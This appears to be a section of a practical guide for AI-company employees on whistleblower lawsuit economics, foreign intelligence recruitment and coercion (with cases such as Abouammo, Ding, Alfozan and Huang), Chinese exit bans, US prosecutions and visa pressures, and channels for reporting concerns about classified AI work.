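Suppose the company dismisses the engineer from the earlier examples after she makes a protected report. She earned $300,000 a year and loses 8,000 unvested units, worth $800,000 at $100 each. She finds a job at the same salary a year later. Her claim has a 30 per cent chance of success and takes four years. It costs her $100,000, which the company repays if she wins, and she values money 5 per cent less for each year she has to wait. These figures are invented and leave out tax, interest, damages for distress and the chance of settling.

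The expected value of suing is:

chance of winning × (award + repaid costs) ÷ 1.05^years − costs

If the court awards only her lost salary, her expected net gain is 0.3 × $400,000 ÷ 1.2155 − $100,000, or about minus $1,000. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Expected value of suing |
|---|---|
| None | −$1,000 |
| Chance of winning 15 per cent | −$51,000 |
| Chance of winning 60 per cent | +$97,000 |
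| Case takes two years | +$9,000 |
| Case takes eight years | −$19,000 |
| Legal costs $50,000 | +$36,000 |
| Legal costs $200,000 | −$77,000 |
| Court doubles the lost salary, as under S. 1792 | +$73,000 |
| Award includes the equity at $100 a unit | +$196,000 |
| Award includes the equity at $200 a unit | +$394,000 |

How the award treats her equity matters most. Including the equity at the old price is worth more to her than doubling either her lost salary or her chance of winning. If the units have risen to $200 by the time of judgment, she has lost $1.9 million, and an award of salary alone replaces 16 per cent of that loss even if she is certain to win. If the company has failed and the units are worthless, the salary award covers nearly all of her loss. She would want her lawyer to claim the equity explicitly from the start and, if its value has risen, to argue for the value at judgment.

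If a lawyer took the case for 40 per cent of the award, she would no longer risk losing $100,000, and the claim would be worth about $44,000 to her on the salary-only assumption. But the lawyer could expect only $36,000 for four years of work, which few would accept. Whether she can find a lawyer therefore depends partly on whether the law makes a losing employer pay the employee's legal fees.

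## Recognising an approach by a foreign intelligence service

An engineer who has lost her job and her equity may have debts, a grievance and detailed knowledge of how her former employer trains its models. Recruiters for foreign intelligence services look for people in that position. They also approach contented employees, usually through what looks like ordinary professional contact, such as an invitation to give a talk.

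### Why a service may go after a person

To steal from a protected network, an intruder has to get in, find the right files, understand them and copy them without setting off an alarm. A researcher already has permission to open the files and knows which ones matter. She can also explain why her team abandoned an earlier method. The reason may not be written down anywhere, and knowing it could save a rival months of failed experiments.

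An insider can also influence decisions, for example by persuading a company to accept a certain customer or lobby for looser export rules. A foreign government can't easily do that by hacking a server.

Recruiting people also has risks for the service. The target may refuse, report the approach, or pretend to cooperate while the FBI listens.

### From the first message to the first demand

Security agencies describe recruitment by a foreign intelligence service as a gradual process. The service selects someone, makes contact under a plausible pretext and builds trust with favours and small requests before it asks for anything secret.

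Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean, pleaded guilty in the United States in 2020 to acting as an illegal agent of China. He had used a fake consultancy that advertised jobs online to select people, and more than 400 sent him CVs. He looked for those who had money troubles or were unhappy at work, and paid some of them to write reports.

Recruiters may also look at where people come from, which suggests where their relatives may live. In 2025 the US Department of Justice charged two men, Chen and Lai, with working for China's Ministry of State Security, partly by helping it find people to recruit in the US military. Prosecutors allege that Chen photographed a noticeboard listing new Navy recruits and their home towns, many of them in China.

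The later steps are clearest in a case from the aircraft industry. In 2017 a university in Nanjing invited an engineer at GE Aviation to give a talk, and his hosts covered his travel and paid him $3,500. One of them was Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer using a false name. By early 2018 Xu was asking for technical details, and then for a list of the files on the engineer's work laptop. But the FBI had already alerted GE, and the engineer was cooperating with investigators. Belgian police arrested Xu when he came to Europe to meet the engineer. A US jury convicted Xu in 2021 and a judge sentenced him to 20 years, but he returned to China in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

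An approach to an AI engineer might begin with an "industry analyst" who pays her $800 for three pages on published papers. He then pays her $2,000 for a note on which methods people in the field expect to work. Next, he asks about a method her employer has not published. By then she has taken money twice without telling the company, so he can threaten to expose her even though neither report contained a secret.

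Some approaches begin with an offer of help. In December 2019, an anonymous Instagram account offered to help Danah al-Mayouf, a critic of the Saudi government living in the US, "crush" a $5 million lawsuit against her, according to The Independent's *Arrest of Saudi for lying to FBI shows kingdom’s reach in US*. The sender insisted on meeting in person, but she refused because she feared being kidnapped.

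Most invitations and consulting offers are genuine. An approach is more suspicious if the pay is far too high for the work, if nobody can verify that the client's company exists, or if the client wants to meet abroad and keep the arrangement secret from the researcher's employer. Questions that move steadily closer to unpublished work are probably the best warning sign, because a genuine client can usually accept "I can't discuss that".

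### Pressure through relatives

Someone who refuses a bribe is no worse off than before, but refusing a threat may put their parents at risk. Resigning does not help, because the service still knows where the parents live. Neither the employer nor the FBI can protect people in another country. A threat may also be harder for investigators to detect than a bribe, because the only evidence may be a phone call from worried relatives rather than a trail of payments.

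The threat can be implicit. A police officer can visit an engineer's mother, ask politely about her daughter's work and leave a phone number. The service may also do the family a favour, such as finding a brother a job, and later hint that he could lose it. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support intelligence work, so officials can present a request for help as a legal duty.

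US prosecutors have proved this kind of pressure in court, though not in a case involving the AI industry. In 2017 people working for the Chinese government brought the elderly father of a former Chinese official to New Jersey to press the son to return to China. Others later left a note at the son's door saying his wife and children would be all right if he went back and spent ten years in prison. A jury convicted three men over the campaign in 2023, and President Trump later pardoned one of them.

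The law gives a coerced employee little protection after they have handed something over. US courts generally accept duress as a defence only if the person faced an immediate threat of death or serious injury and had no reasonable way to escape it, so a threat to a father's pension would not qualify.

### What official advice tells a targeted person to do

In 2021 British security officials launched a campaign called "Think Before You Link". They said fake online profiles linked to hostile states had approached at least 10,000 people in the UK over five years. They advise people to recognise a suspicious profile, realise the threat it may pose, report it to their employer's security staff and remove the contact. The FBI and the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center ran a similar campaign in 2020. The FBI takes reports at 1-800-CALL-FBI.

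It is worth saving the messages, names and payment details before removing a contact. Playing along to collect evidence is a bad idea unless investigators have asked for it, because it can later look like real cooperation. Someone worried about relatives should tell investigators at the start and ask how they will keep the report from reaching the country where the relatives live.

An employee who has already accepted money or passed something on should see their own lawyer before talking to the FBI, since lying to an FBI agent is a crime. Some people hesitate to call the FBI, partly because US prosecutions of researchers with ties to China have failed. A lawyer can make the first contact for them.

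### The Twitter employees

In 2019 US prosecutors alleged that Saudi Arabia had recruited two Twitter employees to spy on thousands of accounts, including those of Saudi dissidents. One of them, Ahmad Abouammo, managed relations with media figures in the Middle East. A Saudi official gave him a luxury watch, which he tried to sell for $42,000. He also received $200,000 through a bank account in Lebanon. His lawyers argued that he had simply done his job and accepted gifts.

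A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022 of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, among other offences, and a judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison. An appeals court upheld the foreign-agent conviction in 2024. The other man, an engineer named Ali Alzabarah, flew to Saudi Arabia the day after Twitter questioned him in 2015. No court has tried him, so the allegation that he looked up more than 6,000 accounts remains unproven.

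The Saudi officials wanted to know who was criticising their government, not how Twitter's technology worked. Chatbot companies' records may reveal more than a Twitter account, because people tell chatbots about their health, politics and work. Employees with access to those conversations could therefore be targets even if they know nothing about training models.

### Linwei Ding

Ding, the former Google engineer, apparently needed little recruiting. The Department of Justice account of his trial describes his dealings with companies and a talent plan, but mentions no intelligence officer and no payment from the Chinese government.

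A grand jury first indicted him in March 2024. Of his convictions, only those for trade secret theft still stand.

Most of the money in the case was pay he hoped to earn. According to the indictment, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered him the post of chief technology officer in June 2022, at 100,000 yuan a month (then about $14,800) plus a bonus and shares. NDTV Profit dates his first upload of Google files to 21 May, so he may have started copying before he had the offer.

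According to the indictment, as quoted by Mint, he circulated a document for his own company, Zhisuan, in November 2023 that said of Google's computing platform, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said he had an intern use his Google badge while he was in China so that he would appear to be at work.

When prosecutors announced the first charges, an official quoted by the US Department of Justice said that Ding was "secretly working to enrich himself and two companies". That account still fits the evidence better than espionage does. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in August, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but called it a "systematic, brazen effort" when he sentenced Ding in September. The descriptions are hard to reconcile, but either could apply to a man stealing for his own start-up.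 MLex reports that the US State Department has since sanctioned Ding's business network, which it could do without a new court finding that he was a spy.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The FBI arrested Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at the company, on 9 October, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

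Prosecutors allege in the complaint that he had no authority to enter the room and that cameras recorded him near it on several dates. Someone using a chatbot account linked to his wife had asked how to capture audio and encrypt a memory card. After the recorder was discovered, OpenAI put a camera in the room, which allegedly filmed him checking behind the television. That model of recorder sells for $24, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026).

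The only charge against Alfozan is illegally intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. A grand jury indicted him on that charge on 27 October, and not for espionage or trade secret theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026). Neither the charge nor the department's account of the complaint alleges that Saudi Arabia, or any other state, directed, paid or coerced him. ABP Live's *Saudi National Arrested For Planting Recording Device At OpenAI San Francisco Office* makes the same point about the department's statement. But the statement also quoted the director of national intelligence on "foreign threats", and a December headline still called him an "alleged OpenAI spy".

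Prosecutors have since described extensive contacts with the Saudi government:

- A member of the royal family was trying to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia, and the Saudi consulate offered to pay his entire bond, as Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*.
- He repeatedly asked Codex, one of OpenAI's own AI tools, about the company's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays the Financial Times, also says he was in touch with the minister.

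Many of these contacts could be innocent. Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee, the Saudi press had praised him, and he had said on a podcast that he hoped to return home eventually. A prominent engineer in that position would probably know officials and receive job offers. His searches for internal details of OpenAI's Saudi meetings are harder to explain as innocent.

The recordings are the strongest evidence so far. In a 23 November filing, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on his computer, including recordings of dozens of OpenAI meetings from September (*Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*, The Straits Times, 2026). He had sorted and renamed the files by content, kept AI-generated transcripts of some, and apparently uploaded some to Dropbox. His phone held a photograph of a confidential term sheet.

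His lawyers call him an overly curious tinkerer and say he has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government. The tinkering explanation looks weak if prosecutors have described the files correctly, because someone who was only testing a gadget would not need to catalogue dozens of meetings. But the catalogue does not show who the recordings were for. He might have wanted them for a future employer, his own business or an official. Records of who opened the Dropbox files would help to settle who they were for.

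In November, prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that he had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. A week later they said they had found trade-secret material on his computer. On 24 November Judge Alex Tse released him on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*.

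The next day prosecutors asked the court to return him to custody because of his Saudi ties, and it scheduled a hearing for 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. His trial is due to begin on 20 January, but his lawyers plan to ask for a later date.

### Jensen Huang

Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that frontier developers use. On 29 October 2026 the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to him. She is not described as his relative. She had been an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and Nvidia customer suspected of helping restricted chips reach China.

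That day Huang called Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed "normal and not unusual", according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Defends Meetings With Woman*. On 8 November he admitted an affair. Lau and colleagues recount that he resigned on 12 November and that the board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied the directors. He spoke to House members behind closed doors for 12 hours on 1 December and testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December.

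| Question | What Huang says | What US officials have reportedly concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Did they have an affair? | Yes | Yes |
| Was she working for Chinese intelligence? | He did not believe so | Yes, with the aim of making Nvidia's best chips easier to get in China |
| Did he know? | No | Officials do not believe he knew |
| Did she get sensitive information from him? | He does not believe so | She passed information to Beijing; no public finding says it came from him |
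| Did Megaspeed smuggle chips? | Chips have reached China, but Nvidia has no proof against Megaspeed | The Justice Department is still investigating |

The officials' conclusions, as reported in the press, are based on unpublished intelligence, so outsiders cannot check them. China's embassy called the allegations "groundless smears and slanders", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang may have been the target*. News agencies have been unable to reach Alice Huang. Prosecutors do not appear to have charged either of them with a crime.

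Huang told senators he had not reported the relationship to Nvidia's board or the government, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). House members said he had admitted that his phone and other devices were not always in his possession. When a senator asked about devices Alice Huang had been able to reach, he replied that he had returned them to Nvidia and now used new ones, according to Associated Press' *NVIDIA CEO faces Senate hearing over spy scandal* (2026). Someone alone with an unlocked phone could have copied messages without his knowledge, so his belief that he gave her nothing sensitive does not show that she obtained nothing.

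It is also unclear whether she influenced him. Huang lobbied for months for permission to sell advanced chips to China, but he would probably have done so anyway because Nvidia stood to earn a great deal from those sales.

Huang also said the government never gave him a defensive briefing, a warning that counterintelligence agencies sometimes give people a foreign service has targeted. US intelligence had reportedly known about Alice Huang for more than a year, and officials may have stayed silent to avoid alerting her. An ordinary engineer therefore cannot assume that someone would warn them.

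### What employers do, and what seems to work

Companies vet applicants, restrict access to secrets, watch for unusual downloads, lend clean devices for travel and ask staff to report foreign contacts. Few companies publish how many approaches or thefts these measures have stopped. Most of the public evidence comes from cases that someone eventually detected, so it more often shows how the measures failed than how they succeeded.

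**Vetting.** Ding joined Google in 2019, three years before the first copying that prosecutors described, so a check when he was hired would probably have found nothing. Alfozan's Saudi connections were public and lawful. US law generally forbids employers from rejecting people because of their national origin. Some government agencies use polygraph tests, but the US National Academies concluded in 2003 that the tests are too inaccurate for screening staff, partly because of false alarms.

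Limiting access reduces what one recruit can take, but the limits need to cover more than files. OpenAI allowed only executives and their assistants to book the conference room, yet prosecutors say Alfozan got in. He could also ask an AI tool about meetings that had nothing to do with his job. A company that gives staff such a tool may need to limit the tool's access to calendars and messages as strictly as it limits access to code.

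According to the indictment, Ding pasted material into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that many insiders who steal intellectual property take at least some of it within 30 days of leaving. Extra monitoring in that period is sensible, but Ding finished the uploads behind his conviction more than six months before he resigned.

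**Searching rooms.** OpenAI found the device in a routine check, two days after the company believes Alfozan installed it. That check succeeded, but prosecutors describe recordings that go back through September, so earlier checks either missed a recorder or did not take place.

**Travel and contacts.** Nvidia's general counsel took loaned devices to China, while its CEO, Jensen Huang, took his own phone and laptop, according to Scripps News' *Nvidia CEO Huang grilled over security risks involving China and advanced chips*. A travel rule is of limited use if the person with the most valuable knowledge can ignore it. Rules on reporting contacts also depend on staff following them. Staff are more likely to report an awkward friendship or a threat to a parent if they expect help, and they will soon stop reporting if the company suspends everyone who does.

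### How much of the record shows coercion?

| Person | Legal status | Evidence of a state's role | Likely motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abouammo (Twitter) | Convicted as a foreign agent | Proved in court | Money |
| Alzabarah (Twitter) | Charged, never tried | Alleged | Unknown |
| Ding (Google) | Convicted of theft; appealing | Not proved for the period that mattered | Ambition and money |
| Alfozan (OpenAI) | Charged with interception; pleaded not guilty | Contacts, but no charge of acting for a state | Unknown |
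| Huang (Nvidia) | No known charge | Officials' conclusion about Alice Huang | A personal relationship; no known intent to help a service |
| Three Silicon Valley engineers | Indicted for trade secret theft | Alleged transfers to Iran; no espionage count announced | Unknown |

The last row refers to Samaneh Ghandali, Soroor Ghandali and Mohammadjavad Khosravi. A grand jury accused them of taking secrets from Google and other companies, according to the US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*.

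Nobody has publicly alleged in any of these cases that a foreign service threatened the person or their relatives. Money is a proven motive only for Abouammo, and there is good evidence that ambition motivated Ding. Among older cases, Katherine Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (2017), which covers 209 people between 1947 and 2015, also found coercion much rarer than money or divided loyalties.

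Six cases are too few to rule out coercion. If it played a part in one case in five, and such cases were as likely as others to become public, there would still be about a 26 per cent chance that none of the six involved it. Coerced cases are probably less likely to become public, because a person who gives in has reason to hide it and one who refuses may tell nobody for fear of what would happen to their family. Herbig's study is also mostly about people in government and the armed forces, where security checks look for relatives abroad. AI companies employ many more people whose parents live under governments that want what the employees know.

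## Dealing with pressure from one's own government

A person's own government can act openly, unlike a foreign intelligence service, which has to hide what it does abroad. The government can refuse a passport, cancel a visa or bring charges, and courts often defer to it when it cites national security.

### China's travel limits for AI staff

In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had advised AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, because they might give away confidential information. The Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* reports that the founder of DeepSeek had turned down an invitation to an AI summit in Paris the month before. He may have had reasons other than government pressure.

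According to NDTV, The Information later reported that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, was holding the passports of key research staff so that they could not leave the country without approval. It is unclear whether the company or the authorities imposed the restriction, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*.

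In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that Chinese government agencies had begun telling some founders, researchers and executives at private AI firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get official approval before any trip abroad. Officials chose people for their importance to the country, not just their seniority or employer, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips (The Business Times, *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*).

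The government does not appear to have confirmed any of these reports. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and China's industry ministry did not respond to its questions either time. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not respond in May. Over 18 months, three news organisations reported similar controls, which makes the general account credible, but it is unknown how many people need approval or how often officials refuse it.

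### The founders of Manus

Manus, which makes AI agents, began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore. Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying the company for $2 billion. In March 2026 China's economic planning agency summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of investment rules and told them they could not leave the country, according to the Financial Times, as cited in The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China*.

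The Financial Times cited three people with knowledge of the matter and said nobody had brought charges. Meta replied that the purchase complied with the law. In April the planning agency blocked the deal in a one-line statement that did not name Meta or give reasons (OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026)).

In August the Financial Times reported that Beijing planned to lift the travel ban once Meta had given up the company. Xiao had told staff he would soon return to Singapore, according to RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA*, although regulators still had to approve the terms of the separation.

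China routinely bars people from leaving the country while it may be investigating them (Fortune, 2026), so the ban does not prove that officials were holding the founders to force Meta out. But if the Financial Times is right that the founders' freedom to travel depended on undoing the deal, the ban also put pressure on the company. US courts can take a defendant's passport too, but normally only after prosecutors have brought a charge.

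### Order 841

The Manus bans came before State Council Order No. 841, which took effect on 15 September 2026. China's Exit and Entry Administration Law already let the authorities stop citizens who "may endanger national security or interests" from leaving. Under Article 4 of the new order, the commerce ministry and other central departments can also stop citizens from leaving if they break rules on export control or technology transfer in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security. Sinocism's translation of the order, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), gives no time limit for these bans, although bans on other grounds in the same article last between six months and three years.

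Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, read Order 841 as requiring officials to identify a violation, so they cannot ban someone merely because of their job or employer. If that reading is right, the order cannot justify the approval lists that Bloomberg described, which depend on how important a person is. The older law's wording about national interests might be broad enough to justify them.

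An engineer could also break the technology rules without carrying a file abroad. Song and Guan warn companies that remote access, cloud storage and even conversation may count as a transfer of controlled technology, and they advise a legal review before an employee joins an overseas competitor. The risk depends largely on which technologies the government controls, and according to RTP, the government was considering adding AI agents to its export-control list.

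The Chinese government argues that Order 841 addresses new risks as more citizens travel and does not restrict normal travel (Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026)). China also has an ordinary interest in protecting its technology, as the United States does. But US export rules mainly regulate transfers of goods, software and technical information, while Order 841 lets officials restrict a person's movement, according to The National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans*.

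In ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026), Georgetown law professor Mark Jia objects that China defines national security so broadly that people could easily be banned from leaving the country without even the order's basic procedural protections. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) argues that the order violates the right to leave one's country, because international law requires restrictions to be necessary and proportionate.

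Human Rights Watch also says that Article 5 lets the authorities stop foreigners on certain sanctions lists from leaving. The translated text does not clearly support this, since the measures it names are refusing documents and entry. But foreigners can face exit bans on other grounds. In July 2025 China stopped a Wells Fargo banker and a US government employee from leaving, though neither was charged with a crime.

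### Challenging an exit ban

Article 6 requires officials to give a banned person written facts, reasons, the legal basis and the available remedies, but they may withhold all of this if notice could affect national security or a criminal investigation. A person who receives a decision can generally ask for administrative reconsideration within 60 days. A central ministry reconsiders its own decisions, after which the person can go to court or ask the State Council for a final ruling.

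Chinese citizens cannot look up whether they are under a travel ban, and usually find out when they apply for documents or try to leave the country, according to BBC reporting in MyJoyOnline's *China tightens travel restrictions for citizens*. A 26-year-old man told the BBC that an official refused him a passport and gave him nothing in writing that he could appeal against. He was afraid he would go to prison if he pressed the matter.

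The rights group Safeguard Defenders found 89 records mentioning exit bans in the supreme court's database for 2016 and 188,760 for 2025. Many of these records concern civil disputes, and a record can mention a ban the court did not impose, so the figures do not measure security bans on scientists. Changes in what courts publish may explain part of the increase.

Legally, an employer keeping a researcher's passport is different from border officers enforcing a travel ban. China's Passport Law forbids anyone to withhold a passport unlawfully, so a DeepSeek researcher could in principle demand theirs back, but the demand would probably fail if the employer was acting with official support.

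When a Chinese citizen who works in San Francisco on a US green card visits China, US diplomats have no right to assist them. If the worker becomes a US citizen, they automatically lose Chinese nationality and enter China as a foreigner. This gives them a claim to US consular help, but some exit bans can still apply to them.

### The China Initiative, 2018 to 2022

The US government has more often pressured scientists by investigating and prosecuting them. In November 2018 the Department of Justice started the China Initiative to counter economic espionage and technology theft. The initiative responded to a real problem. Christopher Wray, the FBI's director, said in early 2022 that the bureau had more than 2,000 open investigations into suspected Chinese efforts to steal information or technology.

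The Initiative produced some convictions for serious offences. The chemist Xiaorong You was convicted of economic espionage over secret formulas for drink-can coatings. But many cases against academics concerned what they had told universities or funding agencies about their work in China, not whether they had passed on secrets.

MIT Technology Review's *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess* (2021) counted 77 cases and more than 150 defendants under the Justice Department's China Initiative. Only 19 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Nearly 90 per cent of the people charged were of Chinese heritage. Courts had convicted about a quarter of the defendants by then. Some cases were still open, and many accused hackers were in China, beyond the reach of US courts, so the conviction rate does not show how many defendants were innocent. The department had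 never defined what counted as an Initiative case, and it removed some cases from its list after the magazine asked about them.

Several of the best-known cases against academics failed:

- **Gang Chen**, an engineering professor at MIT, was arrested in January 2021 over alleged failures to disclose ties to China. Prosecutors dropped the case a year later, after learning that the funding agency had not required the disclosures. MIT paid for his defence.
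- **Anming Hu**, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, lost his job and spent more than a year under house arrest. After a jury could not agree, a judge acquitted him in September 2021. The university later gave him back his post.
- **Franklin Tao**, a chemist at the University of Kansas, was convicted on four counts in 2022. The trial judge threw out three, and an appeals court reversed the last in July 2024, almost five years after his arrest.

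Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese descent, was convicted in 2021 of tax offences and of lying about his ties to a Chinese university and talent plan. His sentence included six months of home confinement.

The US Department of Justice ended the China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who led the department's national security division, said the programme had contributed to a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently. He also said he believed genuine security concerns had driven its work.

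In *Caught in the crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023) reported on a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country, though they did not necessarily leave. An advocacy group for Asian American scholars helped to run the survey, so worried scientists may have been more likely to answer.

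In a 2021 survey by the University of Arizona and the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, about 51 per cent of scientists of Chinese descent said they felt considerable fear or anxiety about US government surveillance, compared with about 12 per cent of other scientists. General unease about surveillance cannot explain a difference that large, although news coverage, as well as the prosecutions themselves, may have widened it.

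### Visas, borders and clearances since 2025

US immigration policy has an unusually strong effect on AI developers. MacroPolo, a research group, estimated that in 2022, 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at US institutions had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States.

In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would "aggressively revoke" visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. But in August President Trump said he would welcome 600,000 of them. Neither announcement shows how many AI researchers lost a visa.

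Xiaotian Liu, a Chinese doctoral student in computer science at Dartmouth College, was among thousands of foreign students whose status records the government terminated in spring 2025. He had no criminal record. In April a federal judge ordered the government to restore his status temporarily, and after many similar orders the government broadly reversed the terminations. His case suggests that someone already in the country can sometimes get a court's help within days.

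Immigration trouble is not always a form of pressure. In April 2025 Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the government had refused a green card to his colleague Kai Chen, a Canadian who had lived in the United States for 12 years. No public evidence links the refusal to security or her opinions, but she still had to plan to work from Canada.

Work in online safety could count against someone applying for a US visa. In December 2025 Reuters reported on a State Department cable that told consular officers to check whether applicants for H-1B visas, which cover skilled workers, had worked in areas such as content moderation or fact-checking. Officers were to seek a refusal if an applicant had been responsible for censoring protected speech in the United States. The department said it did not want to admit people who would censor Americans. Critics answered that moderation also removes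 fraud and child abuse material. The cable's wording could also cover an AI developer's safety staff who decide what a chatbot refuses to say.

US border officers can search phones without a warrant. They searched the devices of about 47,000 travellers in the 2024 financial year, roughly one in 9,000 arrivals. In March 2025 the United States turned away a French space scientist after such a search. France's research minister said the reason was his private criticism of Trump's science policy, while US officials said he had confidential information from Los Alamos National Laboratory on his device. Whichever account is right, a researcher who travels with work files gives officers more to question.

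A researcher can lose their job because of an investigation, even without a charge. On 28 March 2025 FBI agents searched the homes of Xiaofeng Wang, a computer security professor at Indiana University, and the university dismissed him the same day. Wired reported that the university had earlier asked him about alleged undisclosed funding from China. No charge against him appears to be public. He is a data security researcher and does not work at a frontier developer, but an AI company could react to an FBI search the same way.

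A government can also use security clearances, which give access to classified information, as leverage. In April 2025 Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, who had led the federal cybersecurity agency and publicly rejected claims that the 2020 election was rigged. Trump accused him of abusing his office to suppress speech and ordered an investigation. The same order suspended clearances at SentinelOne, the AI-based security company where Krebs worked, although it accused none of his colleagues of wrongdoing. The company said fewer than ten employees held clearances. Krebs resigned a week after the order.

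Ordinary clearance decisions can also be hard on staff with family abroad. Officials consider whether a foreign government could pressure an applicant through relatives. The concern is reasonable given the methods of some intelligence services, but it can exclude someone for a risk they did not create.

| Measure | Main source of the power | Means of challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Visa refused abroad | Immigration law and presidential entry bans | A new application or a waiver; courts rarely review the refusal |
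| Student status cancelled in the US | Immigration law | The school, immigration authorities and sometimes a federal court |
| Phone searched at the border | Customs powers | A complaint or lawsuit afterwards; officers may keep a locked device, and visitors who refuse to unlock it may be turned away |
| Clearance refused or revoked | The president's control of classified information | Usually written reasons and an appeal within the executive branch; courts seldom review the merits |

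Customs officers cannot refuse US citizens entry for declining to unlock a phone. Travellers who carry messages to or from a lawyer should tell the officer before the search, because customs policy requires special handling for privileged material.

Courts are reluctant to intervene in security clearance decisions because the Supreme Court left them largely to the executive in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). But in December 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked Trump's order revoking the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer for whistleblowers. Trump had issued the order without the usual individual review.

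### When the work is classified

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Some staff on government projects need a security clearance, and getting one changes the rules for reporting a concern.

Under the Espionage Act, giving national defence information to someone not entitled to it can bring up to ten years in prison per count. The Act has no public-interest defence, and judges have generally kept juries from considering a leaker's good motives. Daniel Hale, a former Air Force analyst who later worked for a contractor, gave a journalist classified documents about US drone strikes. He said he wanted the public to know how the strikes killed civilians. In 2021 a judge sentenced him to 45 months in prison.

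The usual advice to talk to a lawyer first still applies to concerns about classified work, but a lawyer is not entitled to the classified details without a clearance and permission to see the material. The employee can say that they have a concern about classified work and ask the lawyer to arrange a lawful way to discuss it.

The right channel for reporting a concern depends on the customer. For example, an engineer might work for a company that supplies a model to help analysts identify vehicles as possible targets. She finds that the model was wrong in 8 per cent of tests, but the company reported 2 per cent to the government.

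| | Defence Department project | Intelligence agency project |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised recipients include | Inspector general, Congress, contract officials, responsible company managers | Agency or intelligence community inspector general, agency head, congressional intelligence committees |
| What she could report | A violation of law related to the contract, or a substantial and specific danger | A violation of law, an abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger |
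| If the company retaliates | Complaint to the inspector general within three years, then federal court if she gets no relief | Review inside the executive branch, with no ordinary lawsuit |

An inspector general is an official who investigates an agency from within. The Defence Department's inspector general takes classified complaints through secure networks. The engineer should use these networks, because putting the details in an ordinary email could be an offence. Even if a law protects her report, its contents stay classified, so each recipient must also be authorised to see them.

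For an intelligence project, she can also use the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, which gives contractors a route to Congress for an "urgent concern". The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If it does, the agency head has seven more days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find it credible, she may contact the committees herself, but she must first tell the agency head, through the inspector general, and follow instructions for contacting the committees securely.

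The Act excludes disagreements over policy, so the false error rate could qualify as an urgent concern, but a belief that the military should never use AI to find targets would not. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, had an objection closer to a policy disagreement. She resigned in March 2026 over the company's agreement with the Pentagon and wrote that domestic surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation. OpenAI said the agreement ruled out both. She could make her argument publicly because it did not depend on classified facts.

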